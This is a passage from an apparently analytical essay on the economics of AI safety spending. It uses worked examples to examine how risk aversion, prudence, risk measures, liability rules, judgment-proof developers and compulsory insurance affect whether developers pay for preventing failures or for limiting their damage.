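- prevention: 0.95/95² + 0.05/5² = 0.00211
- damage limitation: 0.9/95² + 0.1/45² = 0.00015

The most cautious of the three developers rejects prevention, as the risk-neutral developer did, but readily chooses damage limitation. For each result, the table lists the guaranteed wealth, in millions, that the developer would consider equally good.

| | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
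|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.0 | 79.4 | 30.3 |
| Prevention | 90.5 | 82.0 | 21.8 |
| Damage limitation | 90.0 | 88.2 | 81.9 |

The $5 million spent on prevention is gone even if the failure still happens, which leaves the developer with $5 million instead of $10 million. At a relative risk aversion of 3, having $5 million is four times as bad as having $10 million. Prevention therefore halves the chance of failure but makes failure four times as bad. Damage limitation also costs $5 million in every case, but it leaves the developer with $45 million if the failure happens.

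With these numbers, developers accept the preventive measure if their relative risk aversion is between about 0.2 and about 1.75, and refuse it if their risk aversion is lower or higher. Greater caution can therefore lead to either more prevention or less.

The order of purchase also matters. Suppose the most cautious developer has already bought damage limitation, so that it faces a loss of $50 million, and is then offered a halving of the probability for another $5 million. It barely accepts, valuing its position at $82.1 million with the offer and $81.9 million without it, even though the offer reduces expected loss by only $2.5 million. In the previous section each kind of protection lowered the return to the other, but here limiting the damage makes a very cautious developer willing to pay for prevention.

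### Probability thresholds

The general result has the same structure as the example. Let u be the developer's utility, x its spending on prevention and L the loss. A developer that buys some prevention stops where

−p′(x) × [u(w − x) − u(w − x − L)] = p(x) × u′(w − x − L) + (1 − p(x)) × u′(w − x)

The left side is the gain from making the better outcome slightly more likely. The right side is the utility the developer gives up by spending the money, whichever outcome occurs. We can compare this developer with a more risk-averse one by rescaling the second developer's utility so that the gap between the two outcomes is the same for both. The more risk-averse developer then loses more utility from each dollar spent if a failure occurs, and less if none does. The first effect, weighted by p, discourages prevention, and the second, weighted by 1 − p, encourages it.

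Peter credits Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999) with showing that greater risk aversion raises prevention if and only if the less risk-averse person's chosen probability of loss is below a threshold. By contrast, greater risk aversion raises damage limitation at any probability of loss, because damage limitation moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, and a more risk-averse person always values that more.

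The threshold is often said to be one half. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) recounts that Dionne and Eeckhoudt's original note used a quadratic utility function and found that risk aversion raises prevention exactly when the probability of loss is below one half. For small losses, risk aversion is almost entirely an aversion to variance. The variance of a single possible loss with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Lowering the probability from 10% to 5% therefore makes the outcome less variable, while lowering it from 90% to 80% makes it more variable.

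A threshold of one half is far too high for large losses. A developer with wealth of 100 and a relative risk aversion of 3 would pay more than a risk-neutral developer for a tiny reduction in the probability of losing 10 whenever that probability is below about 46%. The threshold falls to about 5.4% for a loss of 90 and about 0.5% for a loss of 99. With logarithmic utility, the threshold for a loss of 90 is about 17%. The example's 10% probability is below the threshold for the developer with logarithmic utility but above it for the one with a relative risk aversion of 3, which explains the results in the table.

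These thresholds are hard to use because they depend on the preferences of the people they describe. Peter quotes an early verdict by Briys and Schlesinger that one such result is "of little value" because the cut-off differs from case to case, and softens it only somewhat. Which side of a threshold a developer falls on also depends on the period it considers. The AI agent from the first section rarely did damage in a single run but probably would over 10,000 runs. The probability of damage would be below any plausible threshold if the developer decided run by run, but above most of them if it decided once for the whole deployment.

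Sweeney and Beard proved in 1992 that, under expected utility, no two people can be ranked by caution if the more cautious person must buy more prevention whatever the available measures can do. For any two people, there is some measure that the first would buy more of and another that the second would buy more of.

### Prudence

Peter gives an example in which prevention changes the shape of the risk but not the average or variance of wealth. Someone has wealth of 200 and a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 on prevention lowers the chance to 35%. Average wealth is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same. Without prevention, the person usually ends up with 100 and sometimes keeps 200, whereas with prevention they usually have 170 and sometimes fall to 70.

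Anyone who is *prudent* refuses this offer. Prudence means that the third derivative of utility is positive (u‴ > 0), which amounts to disliking risks concentrated at the bottom of the range. Economists call this downside risk aversion. A prudent person who must face a fair gamble would rather face it when things are otherwise going well. Logarithmic utility and the utility with relative risk aversion of 3 both have this property, which seems a reasonable one to have. Gollier and colleagues describe a 1970 study in which Mao put choices of this kind to professional risk managers, most of whom disliked downside risk.

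It is odd that prudent people buy less prevention, and Gollier and colleagues admit that this conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "prudent". They compare prevention to a raffle ticket. The buyer pays whatever happens in return for a better chance of the good outcome, and is worse off than before if that outcome doesn't occur.

In 2005, Eeckhoudt and Gollier separated the effects of risk aversion and prudence. If a risk-neutral person would choose a level of prevention that leaves the probability of loss at one half, every prudent person chooses less. If the risk-neutral choice leaves a probability below one half, as it would for most AI failures people discuss, risk aversion favors more prevention and prudence favors less. The $5 million measure in the first example illustrates both effects. It lowers the standard deviation of the developer's wealth from 27 to about 20, which makes it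 more attractive to a risk-averse developer, but it also lowers the worst outcome from 10 to 5, which makes it less attractive to a prudent one.

*Cross-Prudence and Optimal Prevention* (2026) gives another reason to put less effort into prevention. It considers a financial loss that tends to occur together with some other harm, such as illness. For people who find financial risk harder to bear when they are also suffering the other harm, this tendency lowers the best level of prevention, sometimes below the level that would minimise expected cost, even though they are risk-averse. An AI developer could be in that position if a costly failure also tended to destroy the public's trust in it.

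Briys and colleagues found that the link between risk aversion and prevention becomes even less definite when prevention may not work. A developer buying a new alignment technique seems to be in a similar position. Dislike of unknown probabilities can raise or lower prevention. In Snow's model it raises prevention, but there the effort also reduces uncertainty about the probability. Alary and colleagues dropped that assumption and found a condition under which this dislike lowers prevention. Research that helps a developer estimate how likely a failure is would fit Snow's model better than a filter that blocks some bad outputs.

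Experiments offer modest support for the theory. Of the studies Peter reviews, two laboratory experiments found that prudent people bought less prevention and that risk aversion made no difference. A third also found that prudent people bought less, but risk-averse people bought more, particularly when the probability of loss was below one half. In one of the first two, people's tendency to distort probabilities explained the data better than expected utility did. Peter considers the shortage of empirical work the field's biggest weakness, and none of these experiments involved AI developers or any other companies.

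### When the bill comes before the risk

All of this assumes that the developer pays for prevention out of the same wealth that the failure would destroy. Often the payment comes years earlier. In 2009, Menegatti proposed a model with two periods, in which the cost reduces income in the first and the loss can strike only in the second. Expected utility becomes

u(w₁ − x) + p(x) × u(w₂ − L) + (1 − p(x)) × u(w₂)

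where w₁ and w₂ are income in the two periods. Spending on prevention no longer makes the worst outcome worse. With income after prevention about level across the periods, Menegatti found that risk aversion and prudence both raise prevention when the risk-neutral choice leaves a probability of one half or less.

The most cautious developer from the first example refused to pay for prevention, but it would pay if it had $100 million this year and another $100 million next year, with the same 10% chance of losing $90 million next year. The measure is again the average of 1/w², which the developer wants to keep low. Spending $5 million on prevention this year raises this year's value by 0.0000108, but halving the probability of the loss lowers next year's average by 0.000495, about 46 times as much.

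Saving can undo this. If the developer instead puts the $5 million in the bank at no interest, it will have $105 million next year, or $15 million after a failure. That lowers the average by 0.000564, more than prevention does. The developer with logarithmic utility would still rather buy prevention, but the more cautious one prefers a reserve. Peter found that the one-period results of Eeckhoudt and Gollier hold again in full once people can save and borrow freely. Prevention and saving compete for the same money, and a larger reserve also makes a loss less harmful, so there is less to gain from preventing it. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, similarly found that, with saving, people whose utility is more sharply curved always choose more damage limitation, but choose more prevention only if the probability of loss is small enough.

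*Disentangling risk and time for optimal prevention* (Chi, Peter and Qi, 2026) separates a person's attitude to risk from the wish to spread spending evenly over time, which ordinary expected utility ties together. The paper confirms that prudence raises prevention over two periods. When people can also save, it identifies a group who are prudent and still choose exactly as much prevention as someone indifferent to risk.

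The choice between these models for AI safety spending depends more on what else the developer would have done with the money than on when it pays. A large developer with investors and cash can move money between years, so spending on research leaves it with less when something goes wrong. The one-period results probably describe it fairly well, even though alignment research comes well before the failures it is meant to prevent, which would suggest two periods. A government department that must spend its allocation by the end of the year cannot build up a reserve, so Menegatti's model fits it better. Monitoring a deployed system differs from research because the developer pays for it month by month while the risk is present.

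None of the models so far covers a failure that leaves nobody to miss the money. If an extra dollar is worth nothing after the failure, the term p(x) × u′(w − x − L) disappears from the condition for prevention, and with it the only reason for a cautious person to hold back. Gollier and colleagues discuss the individual version, a risk of death for someone who doesn't care about leaving an inheritance. What such a person would pay to reduce the risk depends on a quantity called *fear of ruin*,

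[u(w) − u(0)] / u′(w)

where u(0) stands for the utility of death. Dividing it by the probability of survival gives the rate at which the person would trade money for safety. More risk aversion raises it, whatever the starting probability. The case against prevention is therefore strongest for failures that take nearly everything and leave someone to live on the remainder.

### Value-at-Risk and Tail Value-at-Risk

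Banks and insurers seldom write down a utility function. They more often summarise a risk in one number and try to keep that number low. *Value-at-Risk* at 95% is the smallest amount that losses have no more than a 5% chance of exceeding. *Tail Value-at-Risk* at 95%, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. For a single possible loss L with probability p, and a confidence level α such as 0.95, they come to

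- Value-at-Risk: 0 if p is at most 1 − α, and L if p is higher
- Tail Value-at-Risk: L × p/(1 − α) if p is at most 1 − α, and L if p is higher

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10,000 million. Its expected loss is $200 million. Its 95% Value-at-Risk is zero, because 2% is less than 5%, and would still be zero if the catastrophe cost a hundred times as much. A board that targeted Value-at-Risk would therefore see no reason to spend anything. The 95% Tail Value-at-Risk is $4,000 million, since two-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes are catastrophes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which proposes both measures for losses from AI, notes the common criticism that Value-at-Risk ignores the shape of the distribution beyond its cut-off.

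Chong asks what a firm without insurance would buy if it minimised the cost of protection plus one of these two risk measures. Under Value-at-Risk, the best plan never combines prevention with damage limitation. If the starting probability is already within the tolerance, the firm does nothing. If no affordable amount of prevention can bring it within the tolerance, the firm buys no prevention, and buys damage limitation only if it is worth its price. Otherwise, the firm chooses the cheaper of damage limitation alone and just enough prevention to reach the tolerance. Shared costs between prevention and damage limitation, which mattered in the previous section, don't change this pattern.

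Tail Value-at-Risk can favour a mixture, because below the tolerance it depends on the product of p and L, as expected loss does. Chong's main numerical example starts with a 30% chance of losing 1 unit, and makes the two kinds of protection slightly more expensive when bought together. The best plans leave the firm with these probabilities and losses:

| Confidence level | Minimising Value-at-Risk | Minimising Tail Value-at-Risk |
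|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30%, 1.00 | 30%, 1.00 |
| 60% | 30%, 1.00 | 27.8%, 0.995 |
| 70% | 30%, 1.00 | 24.0%, 0.982 |
| 80% | 20%, 1.00 | 30%, 0.93 |
| 90% | 10%, 1.00 | 30%, 0.93 |
| 99% | 30%, 0.93 | 30%, 0.93 |

Down each column, the probabilities fall for a while and then return to 30%, even though a higher confidence level puts more weight on bad outcomes. At 80%, Tail Value-at-Risk is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes. Those outcomes are all failures whether the chance of failure is 30% or 25%. Prevention therefore makes no difference to the measure until the probability drops below 20%, and in this example getting it that low takes more effort than it is worth.

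This resembles Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result, but the mechanism is different. Chong's firm values a dollar the same however poor the failure leaves it. Prevention becomes less attractive because the firm's risk measure stops responding to the probability of failure. In the extreme case, a firm that cares only about the worst possible outcome will never pay for prevention that can't reduce that probability to zero.

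The choice between the two measures can matter more than the confidence level. In the example of the two $5 million offers, the unprotected developer's risk at the 95% level is $90 million under both measures. Prevention lowers the probability of the loss to exactly 5%, so Value-at-Risk falls to zero and the developer's total, including the price of the offer, is $5 million. Under Tail Value-at-Risk, the loss still occurs in all of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the total rises to $95 million. Damage limitation gives a total of $55 million under both measures. Prevention is therefore the better offer under Value-at-Risk, but worse than no protection under Tail Value-at-Risk.

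The example also shows that a developer could easily meet a Value-at-Risk target without becoming safe. Lowering the probability of a loss from 6% to 5% brings the measured risk to zero, so lowering it further to 1% makes no difference to the measure. Tail Value-at-Risk avoids that fault, but at 99% it doesn't change when the probability falls from 10% to 2%, which most people would call a large improvement. Chong's results cover only one size of loss and a single decision. A real developer faces many possible failures, so its measured risk would probably change more smoothly than these examples suggest.

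### Whose attitude to risk

People with a stake in the same developer can face different risks. An investor might own 1% of each of a hundred developers like the one at the start, each with $100 million and an independent 10% chance of losing $90 million. The investor's holding would be worth $91 million on average, with a standard deviation of only $2.7 million, so it makes sense for the investor to want each developer to behave almost as if it were risk-neutral. A founder whose whole fortune is in one of these developers has good reason to want it to be more cautious.

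The more risk-averse person may be the one who rejects prevention. If the preventive measure cost $4 million instead of $5 million, it would save more expected loss than it cost, and the investor would want every developer to buy it. A founder with a relative risk aversion of 3 would still refuse and ask for damage limitation. That choice would leave the probability of failure at 10%, along with any risk this poses to people outside the company.

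Diversification also works only if the failures are independent. If all hundred developers build on the same model and would fail from the same fault, the investor has a 90% chance of keeping $100 million and a 10% chance of keeping $10 million, which is the founder's position.

A whole society can likewise be nearly risk-neutral about scattered failures that are each tiny compared with its total wealth, and should mostly try to minimise their expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits on the misuse of AI in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm, partly so that auditors can compare companies. By that measure, a 1% chance of 5,000 deaths is as bad as 50 certain deaths. This is a sensible way to add up many separate risks, but it is harder to defend for a single event that could overwhelm hospitals and governments, where the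 last thousand deaths may do more damage than the first. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the same paper cites, define catastrophic risks by size, as those that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. These definitions single out large events but do not distinguish between events above the threshold.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates what a benevolent planner would pay for AI safety research, using values of relative risk aversion from 0.7 to 2, a range it describes as comfortably covering the reasonable estimates. It also warns that a few individuals with exceptionally low risk aversion may make the decision to deploy a powerful system. If so, the public is exposed to a gamble that most people would have turned down, and the first remedy is to reduce that exposure by deploying later or less widely.

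A more cautious public would not necessarily want more prevention than those individuals do. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses four values for risk aversion. In the example, the three lower values (0.7, 1 and 1.5) lead to accepting the $5 million preventive measure, and the highest, 2, leads to refusing it. All four lead to accepting damage limitation. To act on the public's behalf, a regulator would need to know not only how much people dislike risk but also how likely the failure is, how much would be left afterwards, and whether the money for prevention would otherwise have been available to help the survivors.

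## How liability and insurance affect a developer's choices

The developers in the previous section had no insurance, and the most cautious of them refused to pay for prevention. Insurance can make them willing to pay. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance tends to replace damage limitation but may either replace or reinforce prevention. This follows from how the insurer sets its price.

### Insurance at a fair price

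Suppose an insurer charges π for each dollar of cover, and a developer buys cover of q. If it also spends x on prevention and y on damage limitation, it ends up with

- w − x − y − πq, if nothing happens
- w − x − y − πq − L(y) + q, if a failure happens

A premium is fair when it equals the average payout, so π = p(x). At a fair price, a risk-averse developer insures the whole loss (q = L(y)), because doing so removes all the variation in its wealth without changing the average. Its wealth is then w − x − y − p(x)L(y) whatever happens, so it minimises x + y + p(x)L(y), as a risk-neutral developer would. Fair insurance therefore leads even a very risk-averse developer to choose the risk-neutral plan, provided the premium responds to the developer's choices.

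Insurance usually reduces how much a developer spends on limiting damage. The developer in the previous section had $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $90 million, and could pay $5 million to cut the loss to $50 million. The most cautious version, with a relative risk aversion of 3, was eager to do so. Full insurance at a fair price costs $9 million and leaves the developer with $91 million for certain. Adding the damage-limiting measure would lower the premium to $5 million but cost another $5 million, leaving $90 million, so the developer buys the insurance and drops the measure.

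Damage limitation and insurance both leave the developer with more money in the bad outcome, so the developer chooses whichever costs less per dollar. The damage-limiting measure costs $5 million and saves $40 million in that outcome, or 12.5 cents per dollar saved, while insurance costs 10 cents per dollar of coverage. If the insurer's expenses and profit pushed its price above 12.5 cents, the developer would go back to limiting the damage.

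### What the insurer can see

Prevention is different because it lowers the fair price of insurance. Suppose the measure that halves the probability of failure costs $4 million. Without insurance, the developer with a relative risk aversion of 3 refuses it. An insurer that can check whether the measure is in place charges $9 million without it and $4.5 million with it. The insured developer is left with $91 million without the measure and $91.5 million with it, so insurance leads it to buy the measure.

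Now suppose the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the measure. The premium is the same either way and the policy pays the whole loss, so the developer would gain nothing by spending $4 million on the measure. The insurer expects this and charges $9 million. A developer with logarithmic utility would buy the measure without insurance but not with this policy, so insurance doubles the probability of failure from 5% to 10%. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care *moral hazard*.

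The insurer breaks even, and the developer has $91 million for certain, whereas prevention without insurance was worth about $83.6 million to it. But anyone outside the contract whom the failure would hurt is worse off, because failure is now more likely. Insurers often leave part of the loss with the client to encourage prevention, but in this example the developer would have to bear about $58 million of the $90 million loss before prevention was worth paying for again. The developer would prefer full cover, even with the higher probability of failure.

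*The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) applies the theory to American health insurance, where everyone in a pool often pays the same premium. It calls damage limitation "intrinsically a substitute" for insurance, while prevention can be a substitute or a complement, depending largely on whether insurers monitor it and reward it with lower premiums. If premiums never respond to prevention, insurance is a substitute for both, and forcing uninsured people to buy it can reduce both prevention and damage limitation.

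In an existing result, risk aversion changes how a developer divides a budget between prevention and damage limitation. A risk-neutral developer spends until the last dollar of prevention cuts the probability of failure, p, by the same percentage as the last dollar of damage limitation cuts the resulting loss, L. A risk-averse developer without insurance stops spending on prevention earlier, when another dollar of it would still cut p by a larger percentage than another dollar of damage limitation would cut L. Actuarially fair insurance makes the two percentages equal again if its premiums reflect both kinds of protection.

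### When the loss exceeds the developer's assets

In these examples, the developer suffers the loss itself. But many AI failures would hurt other people, and a developer that cares only about its own money counts their losses only as far as the law makes it pay for them. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments written in a personal capacity, argues that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless those companies are also liable for them.

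Liability has its own limit, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out formally. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 in damages exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because that is all a court can take. People and firms in this position are *judgment-proof*, meaning that they can't pay in full what they could owe. A developer with assets A therefore minimises

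x + y + p(x) × (the smaller of L(y) and A)

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its system has a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. The table gives the expected savings from three improvements, each made alone.

| Improvement | Saving to everyone | Saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the probability from 2% to 1% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cut the loss to $100 billion | $8 billion | Nothing |
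| Cut the loss to $40 billion | $9.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

Suppose an AI disaster would cause $500 billion in losses, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Prevention always saves the developer money, though only a tenth of what it saves society as a whole. Damage limitation saves the developer money only if it brings the loss below $50 billion. A plan that reduced the loss by $400 billion would therefore save the developer nothing, because the remaining $100 billion would still bankrupt it.

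The worked example with floors shows how much this can change a budget. With $10,000 million at stake, the best plan was to spend $53.1 million on prevention and $65.4 million on damage limitation, which left an expected loss of $91 million. If the developer has only $1,000 million, it buys no damage limitation, because no amount can get the loss below $2,000 million. It spends $27.7 million on prevention, as if the stakes were $1,000 million. The probability of failure stays at 4%, and the expected loss is $400 million, of which the developer would pay only $40 million.

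In theory, the risk of bankruptcy can also lead a firm to take too much care. In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard pointed out that a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on prevention anyway. If the chance of bankruptcy is 2%, a dollar of prevention effectively costs the firm 98 cents. This discount is tiny when failures are rare. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, showed that firms never take excessive care when precaution only reduces the size of the harm.

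Negligence gives a judgment-proof developer a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose due care lowers the probability of harm from 3% to 2%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment falls from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, so it would spend up to $0.5 billion on that care. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, so it would spend up to $1.5 billion. But a court must be able to determine what due care was and whether the developer took it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars favour strict liability because they consider negligence too hard to prove when AI systems are so opaque. Geistfeld disagrees, partly because strict liability could make injury insurance more expensive and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

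### Compulsory cover and punitive damages

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure voluntarily. If the developer with $50 billion insured the whole $500 billion, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover at all, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level. With the square-root utility from the first section, fair insurance is worth buying when

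√(A − pL) > (1 − p)√A

which simplifies to A > L/(2 − p). For a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, the developer would need about $251 billion before it wanted insurance.

Compulsory insurance with full cover restores the incentives to prevent failures and to limit their damage if the insurer can observe how much care the developer takes. Cutting the probability by one percentage point then saves the developer $5 billion in premiums, and at a probability of 1%, cutting the loss to $100 billion saves it $4 billion. If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory full cover makes matters worse, because it removes even the $0.5 billion incentive that came from the developer's own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion in both cases. Even when the insurer can't observe care, premiums that rise with the number of systems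 deployed would discourage the developer from deploying more of them.

Another option is to let only companies with enough assets take part. That preserves their incentive to be careful but shuts out some companies that could easily pay for the expected harm. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed another remedy for losses too large to insure. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much greater the harm might be. He wants courts to award punitive damages when a smaller failure reveals a risk of a much larger one, so that the developer pays for the uninsurable risk while it still has the money.

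The developer with $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss would leave $450 billion of that loss unpaid, an expected shortfall of $4.5 billion. If the same fault has a 20% chance of first causing a minor failure, punitive damages of $22.5 billion for that failure would raise the developer's expected liability by the same amount. If the chance is only 5%, the damages would have to be $90 billion, which the developer can't afford. The proposal therefore depends on these earlier minor failures being fairly common, and on courts being able to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. Unless courts could tell the difference, a developer could also avoid the damages by preventing the minor failures without making the disaster less likely.

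Weil also supports compulsory insurance, preferably in a form that pays only after a developer has used up its own assets. The developer then still has $50 billion to lose, so its incentives weaken less if the insurer monitors it poorly. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, however, he says that liability alone can't secure enough safety research, because much of the benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for it.

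### Trout's case for insurers as regulators

Insurers that observed developers closely could do some of the work of a regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the fullest argument that they could do this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI risks and would presumably gain from a larger market, though he says it did not fund the research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist, two of the company's co-founders, makes the case for a wider audience and compares AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia.

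The argument has five premises:

1. Developers take too little care to avoid catastrophes that would hurt outsiders.
2. An insurer that had to pay for those catastrophes would not share the developers' reasons for neglecting them.
3. Insurers can change what developers do, through premiums, inspections and conditions of cover.
4. They will make that effort if they have a few large clients, large sums at risk and clear rules on liability.
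5. Neither side will agree to such cover voluntarily, so the law has to require it.

Insurance always brings some moral hazard, so by Trout's reasoning it can reduce harm overall only if developers already take too little care. He thinks they do, for several reasons. They are racing for market share, and protection against very rare events wins few customers. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and people often treat very small probabilities as zero. A government might rescue an important company after a disaster. Competitors also get some of the benefit of a developer's safety research and good reputation. As evidence, he cites rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

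He concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem. He takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much, while many start-ups could not. His figures for the companies date from mid-2025. The conclusion also depends heavily on the $20 billion, which is an estimate of what insurers can cover, not of what a failure might cost. A company with $200 billion would still be judgment-proof if it caused a $500 billion loss, because it could not pay the full amount.

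Insurers have some advantages over developers in assessing rare losses. They have no stake in which client gets ahead, and they specialize in pricing such losses. Regulators also make them hold capital against bad years, and in the European Union it must be enough to cover their losses in 99.5% of years. However, this is a Value-at-Risk rule, so it doesn't require capital for a catastrophe that, taken alone, has a 0.4% chance of happening in a year.

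Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. He expects that a broad requirement covering many businesses and everyday harms would spread insurers' attention too thinly and leave out the worst risks. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for events such as attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little power to contradict the parent. He hopes they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients.

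With a $2 billion policy limit, however, the insurer is in much the same position as a judgment-proof developer, because it never pays more than that. Cutting the probability of a $500 billion loss by one percentage point saves it only $20 million, and cutting the loss to $100 billion saves it nothing. The developer in the earlier example would have gained $500 million from the same cut in probability. The case for the requirement therefore has to rest mainly on the insurer noticing and acting on risks that developers overlook, rather than on the money it puts at stake. Trout seems to accept something like this, since he doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that wouldn't change their behaviour, a slightly lower premium probably wouldn't either, and the insurer's influence would have to come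 from inspections and the power to refuse cover.

Trout also treats the probability and severity of an accident as a single dimension, so his framework doesn't show whether insurers would push developers towards prevention or damage limitation. An insurer with a low coverage limit would favour prevention. He notes that earlier theory conflicts on whether to require insurance or minimum assets. Minimum assets may work better where a firm mainly controls the probability of harm, and insurance where it mainly controls its severity.

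### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers are able to make AI developers safer or will put in the effort. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where they think insurers have tried for more than two decades to make clients safer and largely failed.

Cyber insurers had little data, because most companies did not have to report cyberattacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws required companies to report. Past losses were also a poor guide to future ones, because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected rise in ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many clients' premiums.

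Insurers also struggled to judge how well a client protected itself. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a client had set up its safeguards, and they hesitated to demand more in case the client went to a competitor. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a client's revenue and industry. As in the case at the start of this section, the insurer can't see prevention, and the result is the same because a company that improves its security saves little or nothing on its premium.

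Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes kept details of an incident out of the record for fear that someone would use them in court. An insurer can reduce its payouts by making harm rarer or by making it harder to prove, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers will often make it harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff favour reporting rules like those in California's S.B. 53 over more liability. That law caps fines at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

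Trout (2026) replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He says cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain safeguards, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that AI systems should be easier to examine than nuclear plants were, since testers can attack a live model cheaply. Even a crude premium based on size and scale of deployment, he adds, would charge developers more as they expand, and so slow the race. But such a premium reflects only exposure and gives a developer no reason to make a given system safer, so this last argument only partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff.

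Trout agrees that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety, and thinks only reporting rules and clearer liability can prevent this. He prefers strict liability for catastrophes because it leaves less to argue about in court. He adds that under negligence, an insurer covering the whole industry might even resist research into better safeguards, since each new safeguard could raise the standard of care that courts expect of its clients.

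### Insurers' record in nuclear power, cyber risk and terrorism

Nuclear power is Trout's best case. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only operators that belong to the industry's own inspection body, and uses that body's reports to set premiums. Serious incidents have become more than ten times rarer. In the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years, compared with one every 200 years under the government's.

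It is much less clear how much of the improvement insurers caused. Operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The mutual and the inspection body came afterwards, and a federal regulator that could withdraw licences backed them both. Trout takes this history as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers. That is plausible, but the accident itself also gave operators a strong reason to change.

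Trout points out that cyber insurers keep their losses under control and make a profit. This shows that they can price coverage for the average client, but not that insurance reduces the number or size of attacks clients suffer. The safeguards he mentions are too recent to settle that question.

The research he reviews on pollution fits his theory better. Insurance seems to have made catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from underground tanks, less likely or less severe, but it sometimes increased the harm from small, frequent pollution. In one American study of car insurance, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, and drivers required to accept monitoring might respond less.

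Terrorism insurance gives the least support to Trout's case for requiring insurance. Insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, lost $32.5 billion, and then restricted cover or stopped selling it until the government agreed to share future losses. They have since built models of possible attacks, which help them set prices, but the federal programme does not base its charges on risk, and Trout cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard among insurers. He also accepts that insurers have more trouble reducing losses when someone causes them deliberately, partly because attackers can switch to less protected targets. Some of the catastrophes his requirement would cover are deliberate, such as a biological attack by a criminal who had help from an AI model.

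## AI losses that insurers exclude or cannot carry

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI risks, as they did with terrorism after 2001, because they cannot estimate the risk or be sure of surviving the losses. Where they stop, developers and their customers can no longer pay an insurer to take on the loss, which again changes the choice between preventing failures and limiting their damage.

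### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers can usually cover a risk if they can estimate its probability and observe how much care a customer takes, if different customers' losses are independent, if the largest possible loss is limited, and if customers can afford the premium.

The insurance industry's checklist for whether a risk is insurable, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982, has nine criteria. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, concluded that generative AI failed three of them outright, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS gives two of the three as the maximum possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. It describes the third inconsistently, as the frequency of losses in one passage and as their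 average size in another. An insurer needs both to calculate an expected loss.

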